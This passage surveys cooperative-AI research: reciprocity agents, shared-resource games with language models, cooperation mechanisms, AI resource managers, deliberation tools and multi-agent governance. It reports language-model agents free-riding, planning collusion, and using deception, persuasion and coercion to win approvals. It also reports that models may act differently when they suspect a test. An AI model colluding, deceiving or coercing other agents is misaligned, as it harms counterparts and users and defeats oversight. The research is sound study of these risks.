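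Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff plus a share of everyone else's. The share depends on how likely it thinks it is that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σ *b*ᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ

Here *R*ᵢ is agent *i*'s own payoff, *R*ⱼ is the payoff of another player *j*, and *b*ᵢⱼ is the probability that *i* assigns to *j* being the same type. Suppose Bob, a Reciprocator, can give up 1 unit of payoff so that Alice gains 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3*b* to Bob, so Bob gives if *b* is above one-third. The agent starts with *b* at one-half, so it begins by cooperating.

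It then updates *b* by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to explanations that made the observed action more likely. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice is a Reciprocator, a 25% chance that she is selfish and a 25% chance that she is altruistic, and that players act at random 2.5% of the time. If Alice moves first and refuses to give, either she is selfish or she made a mistake. Bob's estimate of the probability that she is a Reciprocator falls to about 2%, and he stops giving.

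Alice's refusal means something else if Bob has just refused to give to her, since a Reciprocator might have concluded that Bob was selfish. To interpret her refusal, Bob needs to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having the agent track what an outsider would conclude from the events both players saw.

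They tested the agent in a Game Generator, which produces a new decision every time. Two or three players take part, and the number of options, the costs and the benefits vary at random. The benefit to the receiver always exceeds the cost to the giver, and players can always choose to do nothing. Reciprocators competed with selfish and altruistic players in a population of ten, where players tended to copy the types that earned most.

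Selfish players won when each pair met fewer than three times, and Reciprocators were the most common type otherwise. With nine meetings, Reciprocators still beat selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes. Cooperation also spread when players met only once, if enough interactions were public. When all players saw every interaction, cooperation survived even if more than 20% of actions were mistakes, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions. Misperception is more damaging because players form different opinions while assuming that they agree. Private opinions caused similar problems for some norms in Santos's work on reputation.

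The Reciprocator's rivals in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a population of 100, included tit-for-tat, a more generous version of it, unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, and strategies designed for extortion. They also included two strong cooperative rules: win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and otherwise switches, and Forgiver, which defects once after a partner exploits it and then cooperates again. The Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all conditions, whether players moved at the same time or in turn. The cooperative rules failed when more than 10% of actions were mistakes, while the Reciprocator tolerated two to three times as many. After a long history of cooperation, it treats a single defection as a probable accident.

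The agent had a considerable advantage because it began with a list of every type in the tournament and only had to work out which one it was facing. An agent that meets strangers online has no such list. The selfish players maximised only their payoff in the current game, so they never built up trust in order to betray it later. The Reciprocator's concern for others is also narrow by design, and agents that value only their own kind could cooperate very well with each other while treating everyone else badly.

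In April 2022, Edward Hughes proposed a different source of cooperation: cultural evolution, in which skills and institutions build up as individuals learn from each other. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract, Hughes called it the fastest known algorithm for generating intelligence and argued that AI systems could develop it through reinforcement learning. Hughes later worked with Aron Vallinder on cultural evolution among language-model agents. The abstract for the Foresight Institute's *Cultural Evolution and Cooperation in AI Agents* offers initial findings and a call for more extensive benchmarks.

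### Language models sharing a resource or a public good

Zhijing Jin's September 2025 talk covered two simulations of language-model agents. In GovSim, agents share a resource that collapses if they overuse it. For example, five fishers might share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, where whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake recovers fully and each gets 120 tonnes in a year. If each takes 20, no fish remain after the first month. If only one takes 20, that fisher gets an extra 10 tonnes that month, but the lake recovers only to 80, which leaves less for all five.

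SanctSim is about a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, and lets agents punish each other. In a three-player version without punishment, each player can keep or contribute 1 unit. Every contribution grows to 1.5 units and is shared equally, so a player gets back only half a unit from their own contribution. If all contribute, each ends up with 1.5, but a lone free-rider ends up with 2. A penalty of more than half a unit would remove the temptation. But if punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff, each player would prefer to leave it to the others.

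In the abstract for *Emergent AI safety risks in multi-agent LLMs*, a related Schwartz Reisman Institute talk, Jin reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often fail to sustain cooperation. Stronger reasoning often made models more likely to free-ride. This is worrying because one might hope that better reasoners would see the benefits of cooperating.

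The GovSim results on particular models date from 2024 and are now outdated, because models' behaviour has changed since then. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models for *CoopEval*. GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in most one-shot dilemmas, though it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. The newer models defected even without extended reasoning, and Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because companies now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced. Jin said in a 2026 talk, *Multi-Agent Generative AI*, that model size made no difference either.

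However, *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points, which requires defecting in a one-shot dilemma. The result shows that newer models follow a selfish instruction more consistently than GPT-4o did. It does not show how they would act for a user who wanted a fair deal.

### Collusion and influence between agents

Agents can also cooperate when they should not. In an April 2026 talk, Sahar Abdelnabi presented Colosseum, a method of auditing agents for collusion, which is one of the three failure modes in Hammond and colleagues' report. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), including Abdelnabi, gave agents joint tasks, calculated how well the whole group did, and compared the result with the same system's performance in normal operation. Separately, they had a language model rate the agents' conversations for signs of collusion.

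Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude under the audit's conditions. In some cases, agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose actions that were not collusive, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only the messages would overestimate the harm in such cases, and one that checks only the outcomes would miss the plan. A bad outcome alone is also weak evidence of collusion, since agents may have coordinated badly. The researchers were looking for collusion, so the results don't show how often agents collude in ordinary use.

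The November 2026 talk by Chandler Smith and Qi Guo was about agents influencing each other. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which relies on arguments, from deception, which relies on false beliefs, and coercion, which relies on threats. In three of the paper's five test environments, one agent asked another to approve something that the second had grounds to reject. Deception raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points on average, persuasion by 19 and coercion by 6.

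These figures partly reflect persistence, because the influencing agents could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. The categories also overlapped, since more than half of the persuasion runs in these environments contained false claims. Still, agents that rejected a request after a threat usually named the coercion and judged the request on its merits, while false claims often worked. Resistance to open pressure is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist deception.

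When two agents negotiated a meeting time, an agent that used persuasion or coercion often got its preferred slot, but many of these negotiations ended with no meeting, which was worse for both agents. Deception caused far fewer failed negotiations.

### Comparing mechanisms for cooperation

*CoopEval* also tested whether changing the rules could make selfish agents cooperate. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, it used a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers added four kinds of mechanism:

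- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. Like matching programs in a program equilibrium, this makes cooperation conditional.
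- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector might have to pay the cooperator 2, which removes the temptation to defect just as a fine would.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation as an equilibrium, although for the basic reputation system this holds only under a weaker definition of equilibrium. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the theory alone cannot predict what agents will do.

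The table shows average payoffs across the four games, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after 1,000 steps of simulated competition, in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to better-performing agents.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
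| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition pushed agents towards defection without a mechanism and towards cooperation with one, which suggests that market pressure need not produce selfish behaviour if the rules are good. Repetition is especially encouraging because it reached 0.99 without outside enforcement. Contracts did best in the initial mix partly because one good proposal was usually enough and the models readily accepted winning contracts. GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

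Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at promoting cooperation. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, and they cooperated even less when given more information. Ratings might therefore fail to keep language-model agents honest in an online marketplace, at least if the agents were given raw histories. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing reputation systems with explicit social norms, which would bring the experiments closer to Santos's models.

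The researchers ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single match-up. In the simulations, the mediators and contracts worked perfectly and cost nothing to enforce. Real agents would need a payment system, a way to establish what each party had done, and someone to settle disputes.

### From simulated games to deployed agents

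Simulated games are useful for showing that a failure is possible and for comparing rules under the same conditions. *CoopEval* kept the models and payoffs the same, so it could attribute the difference in results between contracts and reputation to the mechanisms. Such a comparison would be hard to make in a real market, where companies choose their own agents and nobody knows all the payoffs.

The frequencies are much less likely to carry over to deployed agents, which rarely get a table of points and have to work out what their users want. Many users care about keeping a customer or being fair. Results also depend on the partner. In Smith and colleagues' tests, the same model could influence one model easily and another hardly at all. The tests involved only pairs of agents, so they cannot show how a false claim might spread through a large population.

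Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Smith and colleagues note that this could bias results in either direction, because a model might behave more safely because it suspects a test, or less carefully because it sees no real consequences. Neither their study nor Colosseum measured this directly. Running the same games with more realistic details would help, but the best check would be to compare a model's behaviour in simulations with records of what it does when it trades, negotiates or shares resources for actual users.

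## Studies of people and proposals for institutions

Raphael Köster also uses simulated players, but only to prepare for experiments with people. In August 2025, Köster showed how an AI system can learn to divide a shared resource in a way that encourages people to sustain it. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Köster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, which had 4,952 participants in total.

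### An AI manager for a shared pool

Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager offers units to the players, who each decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200, and an empty pool never recovers. The players can't talk, vote or punish each other, and unlike the agents in GovSim, they can't take from the pool directly.

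If everyone returns about 71% of their offer, growth replaces what they keep, since 0.714 × 1.4 is about 1. With a full pool and equal offers, each player gets 50 and can keep about 14 in every round. A player who keeps all 50 gets 36 more immediately. The pool then shrinks by 50, but this player's next offer falls by only 12.5 because all four players share the loss.

Köster and colleagues designed their manager in four steps:

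1. They recorded people playing 537 games under various managers, including simple formulas, random offers and early AI prototypes.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network sees the current offers, what everyone returned in the previous round and the size of the pool, and predicts how much a person would return.
3. They used reinforcement learning to train an AI manager in games with these imitation players. Its reward was the total amount that the players kept over 40 rounds.
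4. They tested the manager on new people and compared it with simpler rules.

The first test had 640 people in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each rule. Equal offers encouraged free-riding, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. A proportional rule based each offer on the player's share of the previous round's returns. This discouraged free-riding, but anyone who returned nothing got nothing and could never return anything again. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none ended with all four players still active. An even mixture of the two rules kept all four players active to the end in 30% of games.

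Under the AI manager, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the three simple ones. The manager kept 65% of games going to the end, and in more than half of those, all four players were still active. Incomes were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 0 means everyone has the same amount, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The manager typically withheld offers from a defector for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring the player back. It also shared the pool more equally when it was fuller.

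Köster and colleagues then turned this behaviour into a formula that people could understand. Each offer is a weighted average of an equal share and a proportional share, and the weight on the equal share is (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, about 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180. The rule therefore favours the players who return most until the pool has almost recovered, and then moves to equal offers for everyone.

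In a second experiment, the formula did about as well as the AI manager and produced more equal incomes. In a third, with 80 groups per rule, players earned more under a retrained AI manager than under the formula, but their incomes were less equal. Players still preferred the formula, which they considered fairer and easier to understand. However, the researchers had explained the formula to the players who used it, and deliberately told the other players only what the AI manager was meant to achieve. Players may therefore have preferred the formula partly because it was explained to them.

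The imitation players predicted the results with real people well, even for the formula, which was not in their training data. In a fourth experiment, each group played three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI manager and fell under the proportional rule, which suggests that the benefits last beyond a first encounter.

But all the participants were from the UK or the US, and real communities can talk and make their own rules. Elinor Ostrom's research showed that people often manage common resources this way, without a central planner. The choice of goal matters too. In an earlier study, described in the Metagovernance Seminar's *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, an AI whose goal was to satisfy players' preferences devised a way of sharing out an investment that won a majority vote against a human-designed one.

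Dorsa Sadigh argued in April 2022 that researchers often assume people are rational, or irrational in some fixed way, and that these assumptions fail with real people (Cooperative AI Foundation, *What Makes Human Data Special*, 2022). Learning from recorded behaviour avoids this problem. Eugene Vinitsky's talk, however, was about training agents to work with people using little or no human data, because it is expensive and often leaves out rare but critical situations (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, 2025).

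### Using AI to find agreement

Köster's manager had a goal its designers could measure. Manon Revel's November 2025 talk covered a harder case, in which a group has to work out what it wants. According to the abstract in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Revel thinks AI could help societies make sense of disagreement and find shared reasons. But people might also use it to make binding decisions without reflection, or to justify political outcomes after the fact.

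Online tools for finding agreement already exist. On Polis, people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support in several groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation used Polis at its 2025 summer school, where participants broadly agreed that AI systems should be cautious about cooperating rather than too trusting. They disagreed about whether the systems will need explicit rules on when to cooperate.

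Looking for support across groups can favor a statement that fewer people approve of overall. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second counts as better common ground because its support in the less favorable party is 30% instead of 10%. Yet if the parties are the same size, only about a third of people approve of it, compared with 45% for the first.

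The Habermas Machine, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, uses language models to write new statements that a group might agree on. Michiel Bakker, a later seminar speaker, has presented it as a way to help communities deliberate, according to Yale FDS's *AI-mediated Systems For Collective Human Decision Making* (2025). Participants first write their opinions privately. A language model drafts several statements, and other models, one trained for each participant, predict how that person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the participants rank the top four drafts themselves. They then comment on the winner, and the machine produces a revised statement in the same way.

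Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, found that participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. But their groups averaged only about five people. Every participant must first rank some practice statements, and training a separate model for each person becomes impractical as numbers grow, so success in a small group is weak evidence that the method would work for a country.

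Generative Social Choice, another method that Revel and Pénigaud discuss, produces several statements instead of a single compromise. If there are 100 people and five statements, no group of 20 should all prefer the same other statement to every statement on the list. In an experiment with 100 people, participants liked statements that a language model wrote without the full procedure about as much as those produced with it. The extra steps may still be worthwhile because they guarantee that minorities are represented, which a high average rating does not.

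### Why agreement is not the same as a group's will

Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no single will that an algorithm could discover, partly because reasonable ways of counting the same votes can produce different winners. Suppose four people rank three options A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and one ranks them C > B > A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes out of seven. If a first choice earns 2 points and a second choice 1, B wins with 9 points to A's 8.

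People's preferences also depend on how they are asked. Secret and public ballots can produce different results, because a secret ballot protects voters from pressure while a public one makes them answer for their choices. Revel and Pénigaud therefore compare AI summaries to a compass, which can help a group find its direction but doesn't prescribe a route.

They have three main objections to making such summaries binding. Anyone can understand how officials count votes, but nobody can easily check that a language model gave every contribution equal weight. Unlike an elected politician, a model also can't take responsibility for a bad decision. And if people came to believe that a system was wiser than they were, they might stop questioning it.

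The objection about counting seems the most open to a technical answer, since researchers could give a model deliberately unbalanced sets of opinions and measure whose views it leaves out. The objection about responsibility would remain even if the summaries were perfect. It is weaker if elected representatives choose to adopt a summary and defend it publicly, because voters can then remove them.

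Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool called the AI Reflector. People would discuss an issue privately with a language model, which would offer facts and opposing arguments, and a model would then summarise everyone's considered opinions. They suggest that this could be more independent than a citizens' assembly, whose organisers choose the experts and frame the question. This seems too optimistic, since the company that trains the model and whoever writes its instructions would have a similar but less visible influence. They concede that an assembly is better at turning its members into a group that takes responsibility for its conclusions. Nobody has yet shown that the Reflector's summaries would be faithful.

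### Checking whether institutions keep their promises

Bakker's June 2026 talk was about how to check that institutions follow the policies citizens agree on. Tools such as Polis can help citizens turn their views into policies, but there is no scalable way to do this check. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract, Bakker calls it "closing the democratic loop" and thinks leading AI companies need it most urgently because they are likely to be the first to automate much of their own work. The abstract cites a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that there is a more than 60% chance that AI systems will be building improved versions of themselves without human help by 2028.

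Today, employees can object to a decision, leak it or testify about it, and their emails leave a record. If AI agents do the work instead, the evidence will be in their logs. Bakker proposes automated systems that would read those logs, check whether the institution had kept specific commitments, issue signed verdicts and report serious violations to people inside or outside it. The systems would have to protect privacy and security. Bakker argues that governments and other companies could use the same design.

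This approach would work much better for a promise to run a certain safety test before releasing a model, which leaves a clear record, than for a promise to act responsibly, which gives an automated checker little to test. The logs would also have to be complete and hard to alter. Even an accurate log could mislead, as with the "collusion on paper" in the Colosseum experiments. The abstract reports no test of the system, so its error rate is unknown.

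Automated checking conflicts less with Revel's objections than automated decision-making would, because citizens or their representatives would still choose the commitments and people would decide how to respond to a violation. But if nobody had time to review its verdicts, the checker would gain much of the unquestioned authority that worries Revel.

### Should AI cooperate as people do?

While these proposals add AI to human institutions, Gillian Hadfield's May 2022 talk was about how the AI itself should work. Hadfield wanted to reverse the order of most models of intelligence, which start with an individual who pursues goals and treat cooperation as a problem that arises when individuals meet. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Foundations of Cooperative Intelligence* (2022), she argued that humans exist only because they evolved to cooperate, and that the core of their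 intelligence is the ability to read a group's norms and help uphold them.

For example, an agent might reserve tables at ten restaurants and cancel nine at the last minute. There may be no written rule against this, but most people would understand that it is unfair to the restaurants. An agent that could recognize norms would avoid doing it, and might object when another agent did.

Vincent Conitzer, a discussant at Hadfield's talk, had argued that AI agents need not resemble people and can cooperate in ways that people can't, such as by reading each other's code. This conflicts less with Hadfield's view than it seems to, because she was discussing how to build human-like intelligence and go beyond it, while his main examples concern AI agents dealing with each other. An agent that deals with people can't read their code, so it needs some grasp of their norms. Two trading programs with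 no shared customs may be better off with a commitment that both can verify.

The disagreement matters most to designers choosing what to build first. The *CoopEval* results favour contracts over reputation, but its reputation systems had no agreed norms, so they didn't test what Hadfield had in mind. Norms can also be harmful, like those of a price-fixing cartel.

In January 2026, Tan Zhi Xuan proposed developing cooperative agents and institutions together. The agents would infer people's goals and constraints by explicit rational reasoning. For example, a household robot that saw someone lay a table for six could infer that guests were coming and offer to fetch more chairs. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2026) reports Xuan's view that such agents would avoid the uneven reliability of current generative AI and be much more efficient in some applications. But Sadigh's warning applies here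 too, because a robot that reasons well will still misread people if it is wrong about how they make mistakes.

Xuan discussed research on automated negotiation and market intermediaries, which could find deals that people would miss or take too long to reach. But Xuan warned that these technologies need a fuller account of human values and rationality. Suppose a tenant would give up the right to complain about unsafe wiring in return for lower rent. A system based only on stated preferences would classify the deal as a gain for both sides, even though the tenant might also believe that nobody should have to sell that right.

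Haifeng Xu's December 2025 talk also concerned economic institutions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract, Xu presented research that combines language models with economic theory in forecasting, designing rules and deciding what information people receive.

### A plan for governing many agents

The September 2026 panel discussed measures that governments and companies could take. The Cooperative AI Foundation organised it with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They based it on a workshop for 40 experts that the foundation and the Brookings Institution had held at the association's conference in Paris. The resulting memo, summarised in the foundation's *New Memo* (2026), recommends five kinds of action. Joel Leibo and Zhijing Jin were among those who contributed to it or commented on drafts.

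According to its announcement, the panel would discuss who should carry out each action. The memo's summary calls on developers, deployers, evaluators, policymakers and regulators to work together, but gives none of them a particular task. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from the measures.

| Action | What the memo proposes | Who would probably have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard IDs for agents, registries of models, and ways to trace actions to those responsible | Standards bodies, developers and deployers |
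| Evaluate | Tests of agents interacting, including for conflict, collusion and hostile influence | Developers and independent evaluators |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of AI systems | Deployers and the platforms where agents meet |
| Report | Ways to identify and report incidents before they spread | Developers and deployers, with a regulator or shared body to receive the reports |
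| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards | Legislators, insurers and large buyers |

The evaluation proposals have the most research behind them, including Colosseum and the experiments by Smith and colleagues, but most of that research uses small groups and artificial settings. A realistic test might need agents from several competing companies, and Hammond and colleagues note that such evaluations could be hard to coordinate.

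The case for identification rests more on analogy. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* compares agent IDs to the systems that let authorities track a ship's location, speed and ownership. Ships are hard to copy or hide, but someone can duplicate an agent in seconds or change its instructions after registering it. A useful ID would therefore have to show who is currently responsible for the agent and what it has permission to do.

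Automatic containment is perhaps the riskiest of the proposals. A system that can stop thousands of agents within seconds might prevent a market crash, but a false alarm could interrupt payments or deliveries that people rely on. Sandbox trials could measure how often false alarms occur before anyone connects the system to real services.

Most of the incentives would depend on the other measures. A court can't easily hold a company liable for an agent that nobody can trace, and an insurer can't set a sensible price without records of past incidents. The four outside experts on the announced panel worked on standards, AI security and agent safety. None represented a company that builds leading AI models, although such companies would have to carry out much of the plan.
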